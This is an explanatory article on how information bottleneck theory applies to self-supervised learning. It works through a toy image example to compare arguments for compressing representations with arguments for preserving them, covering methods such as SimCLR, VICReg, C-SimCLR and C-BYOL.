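# The Information Bottleneck in Self-Supervised Learning: What a Network Should Compress and What It Should Keep

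## Two views, one loss and the information bottleneck

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data, using a training signal that comes from the data itself. For images, a common method is to make two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and to train a network until its outputs for the two copies agree. The trained network turns any picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, which people can use to build classifiers and detectors with far fewer labels than they would otherwise need.

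According to the information bottleneck theory, a good summary of a signal keeps whatever helps to predict a chosen target and as little as possible of the rest. Several groups have used the theory to explain why training a network to match altered copies of an input works, and to design new versions of that training. They disagree on whether the network should compress its input or keep as much of it as it can.

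### One training step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) described SimCLR, a method simple enough to serve as the standard case. Each training step takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies, or views, V1 and V2, of each image X. Each view is a random crop enlarged to full size, with randomly distorted colours and some blur. Two views of the same image form a positive pair.

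The colour distortion is important because crops from one photograph tend to share a palette. Without it, a network could match crops by colour alone and learn little about what the photograph shows. When Chen and colleagues raised the distortion from one eighth to full strength, the accuracy of their features on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels by 1.3 points.

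Each view then goes through the encoder, a large network (here a ResNet-50, a common image model) that outputs 2,048 numbers, called the representation, R. A much smaller network, the projector, maps R to a list of 128 numbers, Z, and the training loss is calculated from Z alone. Training adjusts the weights of both networks, batch by batch, to lower the loss. Afterward, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder, because R works better than Z for later tasks, for reasons that are still disputed.

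To test what the encoder has learned, researchers usually run a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, feed it labelled images and train a linear classifier on R. SimCLR with a ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet by this test, against 76.5% for the same architecture trained with labels from the start. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes pretraining without labels, followed by fine-tuning or a small prediction head, as a standard pipeline.

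### The loss, and how it avoids collapse

SimCLR's loss is a form of InfoNCE, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It turns training into a multiple-choice test. The network receives one view and K candidates. One candidate is the view's true partner and the others, the negatives, are views of different images. Write z1 for the projector's output on the first view, z2 for its output on the partner, and c1 to cK for its outputs on all K candidates, z2 among them. The loss is

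L = −E[ log ( exp(s(z1, z2)/τ) / Σk exp(s(z1, ck)/τ) ) ]

Here s is a similarity score, E is the average over the data, and τ, the temperature, is a positive constant. SimCLR uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so the loss is the standard cross-entropy loss for a classifier with K classes.

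Suppose there are four candidates, with similarity 0.9 for the partner and 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 for the negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the partner gets a probability of about 0.60 and the loss is 0.75 bits, compared with log₂ 4 = 2 bits for blind guessing. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities give the partner a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01 bits, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. In practice K is large. SimCLR takes its negatives from the rest of the batch, so a batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the loss yields a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things it matches, and much of the later argument depends on this bound.

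A network can do better on the multiple-choice test and still learn worse features. With a temperature of 0.1, Chen and colleagues' network picked the right partner 87.8% of the time and had a probe accuracy of 64.4%. When they dropped the normalisation that turns a dot product into a cosine, the network picked the right partner up to 92.1% of the time, but probe accuracy fell to 57.0%.

The negatives prevent collapse. If the loss only pulled partners together, the network could minimize it by mapping every image to the same point, and the output would carry no information. Under InfoNCE, this solution does no better than guessing because every candidate has the same representation, so the partner gets a probability of 1/K and the loss is log K.

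Other methods avoid collapse without negatives. The easiest to describe is *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021), whose loss adds three penalties. The first is the squared distance between the two outputs for a positive pair. The second applies when the standard deviation of an output coordinate across the batch falls below 1, which rules out a constant output. The third penalises correlation between coordinates, which could otherwise all encode the same information. VICReg reached 73.2% on the ImageNet probe. Some related methods train one branch of the network to predict the other and block the gradient through the second branch. Others assign views to clusters and keep the clusters evenly filled.

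Collapse also has a milder form. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and examined how its 128 output numbers varied over held-out images. The outputs did not vary along some directions, so they filled a space with fewer than 128 dimensions despite the negatives. The researchers proved that this happens in two ways in simplified linear networks. When the alterations vary a feature more than the dataset does, the weights that carry the feature shrink toward zero. In a network with several layers, the weakest directions also grow too slowly during training to catch up, even when the alterations are gentle. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) adds that this dimensional collapse appears in Z, after the projector, but not in R.

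### Counting bits in a toy image

We need to measure information to reason about compression, and a small artificial example makes this easy. Each image in the example has one of four shapes, one of two colours and one of two positions, all independent and equally likely. There are therefore sixteen possible images, each with 2 bits of shape, 1 bit of colour and 1 bit of position. We make a view of an image by keeping its shape and redrawing its colour and position at random.

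Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable A with probabilities p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

With base-2 logarithms, a variable with sixteen equally likely values has an entropy of log 16 = 4 bits. A view is also one of sixteen equally likely pictures, because the redrawn colour and position are as random as the originals, so H(V1) = 4 bits.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

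I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Seeing V2 tells you the shape of V1 but nothing about its colour or position, which are drawn at random separately for each view. Two bits of uncertainty remain, so H(V1|V2) = 2 and I(V1;V2) = 4 − 2 = 2, which is the information about shape that the views share.

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is what B tells about A when C is already known:

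I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

Let A be the colour of V1. V1 determines A and V2 gives no information about it, so the information V1 gives about A, given V2, is 1 bit. Quantities like this, which measure the information in one view that can't be predicted from the other, appear often in the literature on views.

The comparison will use two later tasks, naming the shape and naming the colour of the picture the encoder receives. During training, that picture is a view, so the colour to name is the redrawn one, which is visible in V1 and absent from V2. The image's original colour is in neither view, so no encoder could recover it from them. After training, the encoder receives unaltered images, and the colour to name is the image's own.

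The data processing inequality says that processing cannot create information. If Z depends on the input only through R, and R depends only on the view, then for any task Y

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;V1)

Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one recoding, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. The accuracy of a probe can still depend on how the information is encoded. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on speech, and a linear classifier identified speech sounds from its output with 64.6% accuracy. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same output. The hidden layer cannot have added information about the sounds, but it made accessible what the linear classifier could not use. A linear probe therefore measures how readable information is as well as whether it is present.

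Let T be any encoding of an input X. T is sufficient for a task Y if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). For the shape task, the whole image is trivially sufficient, and so is the pair of shape and colour. A minimal sufficient encoding keeps the least information about X of any sufficient encoding. Here it is the shape alone, at 2 bits. Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, describes a minimal sufficient encoding as one that gives two inputs the same code exactly when they lead to the same prediction of Y. This rule sorts the sixteen toy images into four groups of four.

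### The bottleneck objective and its missing target

Few real problems have a neat minimal sufficient encoding, so it helps to have an objective that trades the two aims off. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed to choose the encoding, which may be random, so as to solve

min I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the information the code holds about the input, which the objective penalizes. The second is the information the code holds about the target, weighted by β. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy state the problem equivalently by fixing a minimum number of bits about Y and finding the encoding that meets it while keeping the least information about X.

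With β at 1 or below, the best code is an empty one. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) explains that this follows from the data processing inequality. I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T), so the reward for keeping information about the target never exceeds the penalty for keeping it. As β grows very large, the compression term has little effect. The toy image shows how the objective behaves for values in between. The scores below are for β = 3, and lower is better.

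| Encoding T | I(X;T) | Score if Y is the shape | Score if Y is the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Shape | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Shape and colour | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Whole image | 4 | −2 | 1 |

When the target column is the shape, the best code keeps only the shape. If we change the target to the colour, the best code for the same images keeps only the colour and discards the shape.

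Tishby and colleagues stressed this dependence. They wrote that compressing a signal to its relevant part is "not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance". In their example of speech, a transcript takes up far less room than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but a listener who wants to know who is speaking needs other parts of the signal. The second variable, Y, defines what is relevant, and their method assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known.

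Self-supervised training has no such Y. There are no labels, and one encoder may serve many later tasks, which usually haven't been chosen yet. The usual solution is to use the second view in place of the label. Domb, for instance, derives training losses from the bottleneck for labelled data, but without labels has to replace the label term with a proxy, the prediction of one view from another. In the toy world, with V1 as the input and V2 as the target, the scores are the same as in the shape column. The best code keeps the shape and drops the colour, so it works for later tasks that need shape but not for those that need colour. The substitution makes the objective computable, but it relies on an assumption about the later tasks, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

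### Compression or preservation, and at which layer

Researchers describe these losses both as preserving information and as discarding it, sometimes in the same paper. Van den Oord and colleagues wrote that their method encodes signals to preserve as much of the mutual information between them as possible, and also that it discards low-level detail and noise. Bardes and colleagues based VICReg on preserving the information content of the outputs, and designed its projector, which they call an expander, to eliminate whatever differs between the two views.

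These statements are compatible as long as one keeps track of which information they concern. Maximising the information shared by the two outputs does not by itself determine whether the network compresses. By the data processing inequality, the two outputs in the toy world can share at most the 2 bits that the views share. A network that outputs only the shape reaches this maximum, and so does one that copies the entire view, including colour and position.

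In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a review of the field, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) observe that most self-supervised methods maximise the information between the two outputs with no explicit penalty on anything else. A reversible network would satisfy that aim perfectly, yet several studies report compressed representations. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun's explanation is that a network can lower its loss by making one output easier to predict from the other, and an output with less information is easier to predict. The toy example gives this limited support. If we add a coordinate for colour to the VICReg output, the two views disagree on it half the time, which increases the distance term. This is a reason to expect compression in the outputs used to compute the loss, but it does not establish what happens elsewhere in the network.

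Much of the theory leaves out that distinction. In Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun's own framework, an encoder turns each view into a single output, Z. One decoder uses Z to predict the other view, and another uses it to predict the label. In practice, the loss is computed on Z and the later task uses R, with a projector in between. (Notation varies between papers. Chen and colleagues write h for the representation, and Bardes and colleagues write Y, the usual symbol for a task.) Suppose, in the toy world, that R holds all 4 bits of the view and that the projector passes on only the 2 bits of shape. Then the loss is computed on a perfectly compressed code, but a classifier given R can name the colour every time, while one given Z would have to guess and would be right half the time.

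## The case for compression: keep only what two views share

A network that trains without labels has no direct way to tell which information is useful. Researchers who favour compression propose that the best representation contains everything two views of an image share and nothing that appears in only one of them.

Anyone who wants to compress needs a rule like this, because discarding information is never safe for every task. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* that whenever an encoding discards information about a discrete input, there is some label that the input helps to predict and about which the encoding holds no information. For a code that keeps only the shape of a toy image, colour is such a label. A method that compresses therefore needs a reason to believe that the tasks people will care about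 do not depend on what it drops.

### The multi-view assumption

The usual reason is twelve years older than SimCLR. Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-View Learning*, studied data that arrive in two parts, such as the video and the audio of one person, or a document and its translation. They wanted to know how unlabelled pairs could help a learner that has only a few labels. Their multi-view assumption is that, for some small number ε,

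I(Y;V1|V2) ≤ ε and I(Y;V2|V1) ≤ ε

Someone who has already seen one view therefore learns at most ε bits more about the task Y from the other. The views only have to carry the same information about the task, even if neither predicts it well. If a bird is too far from the camera for anyone to name its species, both views may be equally useless for that task, and ε is still 0.

In the toy world, ε is 0 for the shape task because both views show the shape. If the task is to name the colour of V1, I(Y;V1|V2) is 1 bit, which is all the information in the answer, so the assumption fails completely.

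When the two views are altered copies of one image, whether the assumption holds depends on the alterations. Federici and colleagues showed that if each copy retains all the information the original has about the label, then ε is 0. An engineer who chooses crops and colour distortions is therefore assuming that they preserve what later tasks need. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, defend this assumption for ordinary alterations because they change an image's style but not its content, and later tasks need only the content. They also note that it can fail, for example when added noise hides the object.

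### Superfluous and predictive bits

Let Z1 be an encoding that depends on V1 alone. The chain rule of mutual information gives two ways to count what Z1 holds about both views together:

I(V1,V2;Z1) = I(Z1;V2) + I(V1;Z1|V2)

I(V1,V2;Z1) = I(V1;Z1) + I(V2;Z1|V1)

The last term of the second line is zero, because V2 can add nothing about Z1 once V1 is known. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(V1;Z1) = I(V1;Z1|V2) + I(Z1;V2)

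The superfluous information, I(V1;Z1|V2), is the information in Z1 about its own view, V1, that cannot be predicted from the other view, V2. The predictive information is I(Z1;V2).

An encoder that copies the whole toy view keeps 4 bits, of which 2 are superfluous (colour and position) and 2 are predictive (shape). An encoder that outputs only the shape keeps just the 2 predictive bits. Both solve the shape task perfectly. A code for shape and colour has 1 superfluous bit and 2 predictive bits, and a code for colour alone has 1 superfluous bit and no predictive bits.

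The multi-view assumption makes it safe to delete the superfluous part. The information about the task that Z1 loses is I(V1;Y|Z1), and it has a simple upper bound:

I(V1;Y|Z1) ≤ I(V1;Y,V2|Z1) = I(V1;V2|Z1) + I(V1;Y|V2,Z1)

The inequality holds because V1 reveals at least as much about Y and V2 together as about Y alone. If Z1 is sufficient for V2, then I(V1;V2|Z1) is zero. Because Z1 comes from V1, conditioning on it cannot increase what V1 reveals about Y, so the remaining term is at most I(V1;Y|V2), which is at most ε by assumption. Such a code can therefore drop every superfluous bit and lose at most ε bits about the task.

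Sridharan and Kakade had already stated this result in a closing note on the information bottleneck, where they remarked that it was unclear how to apply the method without knowing the data distribution. They also used the result to bound prediction error. For any loss between 0 and 1, the best predictor that uses only Z1 has an expected loss at most √ε higher than the best predictor that uses both views. The square root makes this guarantee weak, since an ε of only 0.01 bits still allows an error rate ten percentage points higher.

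Tsai and colleagues carried the result over to self-supervised learning, where the second view is the training signal. They compared an encoding of V1 that is sufficient for V2 with one that is minimal sufficient:

I(V1;Y) ≥ I(Z_suf;Y) ≥ I(Z_min;Y) ≥ I(V1;Y) − ε

The minimal encoding never contains more information about the task than the sufficient one, so if compression helps, it must be for another reason. The usual explanations are that compression helps when labels are scarce and that it makes the encoding less sensitive to small changes in the input.

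They also proved that the minimal encoding still contains I(V1;V2|Y) bits that the task does not need. If the task in the toy world is to sort the four shapes into two equal groups, it needs 1 bit, but the minimal encoding keeps both bits of shape. Comparing these views cannot remove the extra bit, because both contain it. Removing it would require different views, which is the idea behind InfoMin, a proposal by Tian and colleagues to choose views that share little beyond what the task needs.

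What the minimal encoding keeps depends heavily on the choice of views. Federici and colleagues showed that if the views share only the label information, the minimal encoding is the one the ordinary bottleneck would find with labels. If the views are identical, the superfluous term is zero for every encoding, so nothing can be dropped and the aim becomes InfoMax, which maximises the information a representation carries.

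The guarantee covers two views and does not automatically extend to three. Federici and colleagues give a counterexample in which each of three views is an independent coin flip and the task is to predict whether the first and third coins differ. The assumption holds with ε = 0 for the first and second views, and for the second and third. It fails for the first and third, because someone who knows one of those coins learns the whole answer from the other.

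### A loss that penalises superfluous bits

To get a training loss, Federici and colleagues start from the two parts of the split, with a weight λ1 on the predictive part:

L1 = I(V1;Z1|V2) − λ1 I(Z1;V2)

A matching loss L2 covers the second view. Neither can be computed directly, so the derivation replaces each term with something that can.

The encoders in this method are random. For each view, the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, and the code is a draw from it. Write p1(z|v1) and p2(z|v2) for the distributions from the two encoders, which may share all their weights. The superfluous information is the average, over pairs of views and draws of z, of

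log [ p1(z|v1) / p1(z|v2) ]

Here p1(z|v2) is the distribution of Z1 for someone who sees only the second view. Computing it would mean averaging over every first view that could accompany v2. The second encoder's own output, p2(z|v2), is available at once and can stand in for it. The cost of the swap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero when they agree and never negative. Averaged over pairs,

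I(V1;Z1|V2) = KL( p1(z|v1) ‖ p2(z|v2) ) − KL( p1(z|v2) ‖ p2(z|v2) )

Dropping the subtracted divergence leaves an upper bound on the superfluous information. The bound is exact when the second encoder's distribution matches the distribution of Z1 given V2.

The predictive term is easier. Z2 comes from V2, so by the data processing inequality I(Z1;V2) ≥ I(Z1;Z2). Averaging L1 and L2, putting in both bounds and rescaling gives

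L = −I(Z1;Z2) + β · ½ [ KL(p1 ‖ p2) + KL(p2 ‖ p1) ]

with β = 2/(λ1 + λ2). Training maximises the information that the two codes share and penalises the symmetrised divergence between the distributions from which they come.

Suppose a toy encoder reports the shape exactly and the colour correctly nine times out of ten. Its code holds 0.53 superfluous bits. Two views of one image differ in colour half the time. When they do, the divergence is 2.54 bits, so the average penalty is 1.27 bits, more than twice the true surplus. The two colours are independent, so the encoder can remove the whole penalty by dropping the colour, without reducing I(Z1;Z2).

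Training requires an estimate of the shared information, which InfoNCE can provide. Federici and colleagues raise β slowly from a tiny value because a large β at the start makes the encoder give every input the same code, which also makes the divergence zero. With β at 0, nothing discourages the encoder from keeping superfluous information, and with β above 1 it may discard shared information as well.

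When the two Gaussians have the same fixed variance, their divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means. Tsai and colleagues arrive at the same penalty using deterministic encoders, which add no noise. They want a code that the other view can predict, so they minimise H(Z1|V2). Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun note that for deterministic encoders this is the same goal as minimising the superfluous information, although for continuous data the information itself can be infinite. Under a Gaussian model of the prediction, H(Z1|V2) becomes the squared distance between the two outputs, which is also the first of VICReg's three penalties. A method that pulls the outputs for two views together is therefore applying a form of compression penalty, even if it was not designed to.

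### Compressing SimCLR and BYOL

Another version of the bottleneck comes from work with labels. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, suspected that classifiers are fragile and overconfident partly because they retain too much information about their training data. For an input X, a target Y and a code Z, he proposed

min I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Y;Z)

Since I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z), this is the ordinary information bottleneck with β = γ + 1. It has a practical advantage as a gauge. I(X;Z|Y), which Fischer calls the residual information, is zero for a perfectly compressed code, so its value shows directly how many bits are surplus. The total I(X;Z) does not show this unless one knows in advance how many bits the task requires. Fischer bounds the residual with a "backward encoder" b(z|y), a distribution that guesses the code from the target:

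I(X;Z|Y) ≤ E[ log e(z|x) − log b(z|y) ]

where e(z|x) is the encoder's distribution. As in the derivation above, a distribution that the network can supply replaces one that it cannot compute.

Lee, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *Compressive Visual Representations*, put the second view in place of the label and moved the weight to the residual term, so that a larger β means stronger compression:

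min β I(V1;Z1|V2) − I(Z1;V2)

SimCLR already contains most of what this objective needs. Its loss uses the quantity exp(s(z1, z2)/τ), where s is the cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this is, up to a constant, the density of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere. The peak lies at z2, and the concentration around it is 1/τ. SimCLR's fraction therefore equals

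b(z1|v2) / Σk b(z1|vk)

with the constants cancelling, so the backward encoder was there all along. The missing part is a random encoder, because SimCLR assigns each view a single point, which amounts to an infinite concentration. Lee and colleagues make the concentration finite and draw z at random near the projector's output for V1. Their compressed version, C-SimCLR, has the loss

L = β [ log e(z|v1) − log b(z|v2) ] − log [ b(z|v2) / Σk b(z|vk) ]

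plus the same expression with the views swapped. It adds no trainable weights.

The concentrations are constants, so the average of the first bracket depends on the networks only through the cosine between the two outputs. The compression term in effect adds a pull between partners, without using negatives. It applies in the loss space, while later tasks still use the noiseless representation from before the projector.

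BYOL, the other method that Lee and colleagues compressed, has no negatives. One network, the online encoder, sees a view and predicts what a second network, the target encoder, outputs for the other view. The target encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the online encoder's weights. The loss is 2 − 2 cos of the angle between prediction and target. The conditional entropy bottleneck needs an input, a code and a target, and Lee and colleagues assign the roles as follows:

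- The input is V1, and the code z is a random draw around the online encoder's output for V1.
- The target y is the target encoder's output for the same view, V1, with no gradient flowing back through it.
- The backward encoder is a small two-layer network that guesses z from y.
- A linear layer predicts the target encoder's output from z. Here they substitute y′, the output for V2, which gave better results.

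C-BYOL then minimises

β [ log e(z|v1) − log b(z|y) ] − log d(y′|z)

where d is the distribution around the linear layer's prediction. With a concentration of 2, the last term equals the original BYOL loss up to a constant. The compression term differs from the one in C-SimCLR. It removes whatever the target encoder's output for V1 cannot account for, and V2 enters only through the prediction. C-BYOL with a ResNet-50 reached 76.0% on the ImageNet probe, half a point below the same architecture trained with labels.

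Lee and colleagues also argue that compression may make an encoder less sensitive to small changes in the input. If the encoder's distributions for an image and a slightly altered copy are far apart, the encoder must change quickly somewhere between the two. The divergence that C-SimCLR penalises gives a lower limit on how quickly. Reducing it is therefore consistent with a smoother and more robust encoder but, as they acknowledge, does not guarantee one, because the encoder can still change abruptly when the lower limit is small.

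### The fewest bits that serve every unaffected task

In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) asked how few bits a stored code needs to serve a whole family of later tasks, including tasks not specified in advance.

They call two inputs equivalent if an alteration turns one into the other, and a task invariant if equivalent inputs always have the same label probabilities. The family consists of all invariant tasks. In the toy world, all images with the same shape are equivalent, so naming the shape is an invariant task and naming the colour is not.

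One task can stand for the entire family. Let M(X) be a label that is the same for two inputs exactly when they are equivalent. The label probabilities of every invariant task depend on the input only through M(X), so a code that predicts M(X) perfectly can do as well as the full image on all of them. Dubois and colleagues proved that the largest loss over all invariant tasks, compared with using the full image, equals the uncertainty about M(X) that the code leaves. Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to stay within a permitted error, then yields

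Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ

Here δ is the extra prediction loss, in bits, that we accept on any invariant task. The formula holds until δ reaches H(M(X)), where the rate falls to zero. A toy image that takes 4 bits to store needs only 2 bits for perfect prediction, or 1.5 bits if we accept a loss of half a bit. Storing 100 fair coin flips takes 100 bits, but a task that ignores their order needs only the number of heads, which takes about 4.4 bits.

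The training objective follows the same trade:

min I(X;Z) + β H(M(X)|Z)

Usually nobody can write M(X) down, and the engineer has only a program that alters images. Dubois and colleagues therefore encode an altered image A(X) and ask the code to identify the original:

min I(A(X);Z) + β H(X|Z)

A learned probability model of the codes bounds the first term by the number of bits needed to store a code. InfoNCE handles the second term, since picking a view's partner out of many candidates is a way of recognising the original image. The result is a contrastive loss with an explicit penalty on the number of bits stored. A compressor built on this approach needed about a thousandth of JPEG's bits on ImageNet without hurting classification.

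This framework guarantees performance on every invariant task at once. However, the guarantee depends on how the family of tasks is defined, and considering only invariant tasks has much the same effect as setting ε to 0.

When bits are scarce, selective compression can help even if it discards some relevant features. Stiles and Wornell (2026) compared two ways of allocating a limited number of bits on Gaussian data. A specialist objective concentrates them on a few directions that matter more than average for later tasks, while a generalist objective spreads them evenly over the whole input. Stiles and Wornell proved that if the specialist leaves out something the tasks need, it has lower average loss than the generalist when bits are scarce but higher loss when bits are plentiful.

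### Why fewer bits should help with finite data

Tsai and colleagues' inequality allows the minimal code no more task information than a larger one. The case that it is nevertheless better rests largely on learning from a limited number of labelled examples. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, supplied the mathematics for discrete variables. Suppose someone fixes an encoding T, collects m labelled examples and estimates I(Y;T) from them. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a chosen risk of failure, the estimate differs from the true value by at most D1 + D2, where

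D1 = log m · √( log(4/δ) / (2m) ) · (3|T| + 2)

D2 = ( |T||Y| + |T| + |Y| − 3 ) / m

Here |T| and |Y| are the numbers of values that the code and the label can take. The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, which could even be infinite. It depends mainly on the size of the code, because |Y| appears only in D2, which shrinks faster than D1 as m grows.

A code for shape has 4 values and a copy of the toy image has 16, so the factor 3|T| + 2 is 14 for the shape code and 50 for the copy. The copy therefore needs about 13 times as many examples for the same guarantee. In general, a code that spreads its inputs evenly over b bits has 2^b values, so each superfluous bit roughly doubles the possible error and quadruples the number of examples needed to offset this. With too few examples, a large code can seem to predict labels because of coincidences in the sample.

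This version of the bound fits the self-supervised case well if the labelled examples were not used to train the encoder. When the same sample is also used to choose the code T, the bounds are looser. Shamir and colleagues showed that these looser bounds depend on how much the code's distribution varies across inputs, and fall to zero for a code that ignores its input. A simplified form of them does include the number of possible inputs.

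For real networks, the theorem motivates compression but does not guarantee that it helps. SimCLR's Z consists of 128 real numbers, which can take so many values that the bound is useless as it stands. The predicted pattern does appear on a small scale. With ten labelled handwritten digits, Federici and colleagues' compressed codes gave 97.1% accuracy, against 54.0% for codes trained without the penalty. With all 60,000 labels, the gap shrank to about two points.

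### Compression without a penalty

Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun's explanation of why losses without a compression term compress anyway begins with a lower bound on the information that the two outputs share:

I(Z1;Z2) ≥ H(Z1) + E[ log q(z1|z2) ]

where q is any model that predicts one output from the other. With labels, the corresponding bound is

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log q(y|z) ]

In supervised learning, the entropy of the labels, H(Y), is fixed, so the network can improve only by making Z more informative about them. Without labels, the target is itself an output of the network, so the network can also improve by simplifying Z1. The easiest way to do that is to remove whatever Z2 cannot predict. Unless something keeps H(Z1) from falling too far, the outputs collapse. If something does, they should keep their shared content and lose much of the rest. The shrinking weights in the linear networks of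 Jing and colleagues fit this account.

Whether a loss rewards discarding what the views do not share depends on details that the bound leaves open. Exact mutual information does not reward it, since adding the colour to a toy encoder's output raises H(Z1) and H(Z1|Z2) by the same 1 bit and leaves I(Z1;Z2) unchanged. Practical losses can reward it because of how they limit the outputs. SimCLR, for example, scales every output to length 1 before comparing it with others. If half of the squared length encodes colour, the cosine between partners is 1 when their colours match and 0 when they do not. If the whole length encodes shape, the cosine is always 1, and the loss can be lower.

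VICReg limits the outputs differently, by penalizing any coordinate whose standard deviation is below 1. The four toy shapes can fill three uncorrelated coordinates with values of +1 and −1, and partners then agree on all three. A fourth coordinate has no shared information left to use. It can copy the colour, which increases the distance between partners, stay constant, which incurs the variance penalty, or repeat part of the shape, which incurs the covariance penalty. The weights on the three penalties determine which option gives the lowest total loss, and so whether Z keeps the colour.

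## The case for preservation: keep as much as possible

Nobody knows in advance which parts of an image will matter for later tasks, so a cautious designer might try to keep all of it. In 1988, Ralph Linsker proposed a rule of this kind, the InfoMax principle, in a study of simple networks that model perception. Under this rule, a network should adjust its weights until its output carries as much information as possible about its input.

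When an encoder is deterministic and its output takes discrete values, I(X;Z) equals H(Z), so following the principle means making the output vary as much as possible from one input to the next. In the toy world, copying the whole picture scores 4 bits and naming only the shape scores 2. Because a lossless copy gets the highest score without learning anything, most later methods instead maximise the information between two parts of a signal. Contrastive predictive coding, the method that introduced InfoNCE, matches a summary of the signal so far with what comes next. Deep InfoMax, which Hjelm and colleagues published in 2019, matches a whole image with its local patches. Methods that train on altered copies maximise I(Z1;Z2), the information shared by the outputs for two views.

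This change reduces what there is to preserve, because an encoder that names only the toy shape already reaches the maximum.

### An entropy term and a prediction term

The lower bound that Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun used to explain compression also shows where preservation comes from:

I(Z1;Z2) ≥ H(Z1) + E[ log q(Z1|Z2) ]

The entropy H(Z1) is the most information Z2 could provide about Z1. The second term measures how well a model q predicts Z1 from Z2, and so how much of that information Z2 does provide. The bound is lower than the true value by the average KL divergence between q and the real distribution of Z1 given Z2.

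The table gives the bound, in bits, for four toy encoders. The last column uses an incorrect q, which assigns probability 0.9 to two partners having the same colour and 0.9 to their having the same position. The true probability is 0.5 for each.

| Output | Entropy | Prediction, exact q | Bound, exact q | Bound, mistaken q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
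| Shape and colour | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.26 |
| Whole view | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0.53 |

With the exact q, all outputs that contain the shape score the same. With the mistaken q, including the colour adds 1 bit to the entropy term but takes 1.74 bits from the prediction term, so the shape alone scores highest. Practical losses use a similarly mistaken q, a fixed similarity function centred on the partner's output, which gives the best score when partners agree. The entropy term therefore preserves information, while the choice of q in the prediction term makes the output invariant to the alterations.

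Entropy is an awkward target when outputs are real numbers. A network can double all its outputs and gain 1 bit per coordinate without learning anything about the image. If the outputs fill fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, the entropy is not even well defined. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, handle the second problem by adding Gaussian noise to the output before taking its entropy. The bound stays valid because noise can only remove information. With a Gaussian q of width τ, it becomes, in natural logarithms,

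I(Z1;Z2) ≥ H(Z1 + noise) − E‖Z1 − Z2‖² / (2τ²) − C

where C is a constant. Maximising the right-hand side spreads the outputs out and pulls partners together.

The first problem requires a limit on the scale of the outputs, and the choice of limit determines which distribution has the most entropy. If the outputs have zero mean and a fixed total variance, the entropy is highest for a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. If they all have the same length, as in SimCLR, it is highest for the uniform distribution on a sphere. If each output must be one of K clusters, it is highest when all clusters are equally likely. Kappiyath and colleagues warn that two losses can share one of these target distributions without being equivalent.

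### Sorting the losses

*The Role of Entropy and Reconstruction in Multi-View Self-Supervised Learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Blaas et al., 2023) examines which losses maximise this bound, covering contrastive, clustering and distillation methods. The table also includes the decorrelation losses.

| Family | Prediction term | What keeps the entropy up |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | Similarity between partners | Negatives, which push outputs apart |
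| Clustering (SwAV, DeepCluster) | Guessing the partner's cluster | Clusters of roughly equal size |
| Decorrelation (VICReg, Barlow Twins) | Agreement between partners, coordinate by coordinate | Fixed or minimum variance, and uncorrelated coordinates |
| Distillation (BYOL, DINO) | Predicting a slowly changing target network | No explicit term |

SimCLR is the usual example of a method that maximises mutual information, but the proof does not quite apply to it, because the InfoNCE bound needs independent negatives and SimCLR's include both views of every other image in the batch. Methods that take negatives only from the other branch do maximise the bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues still regard SimCLR's loss as a good proxy, because pushing outputs apart on a sphere moves them toward the uniform distribution.

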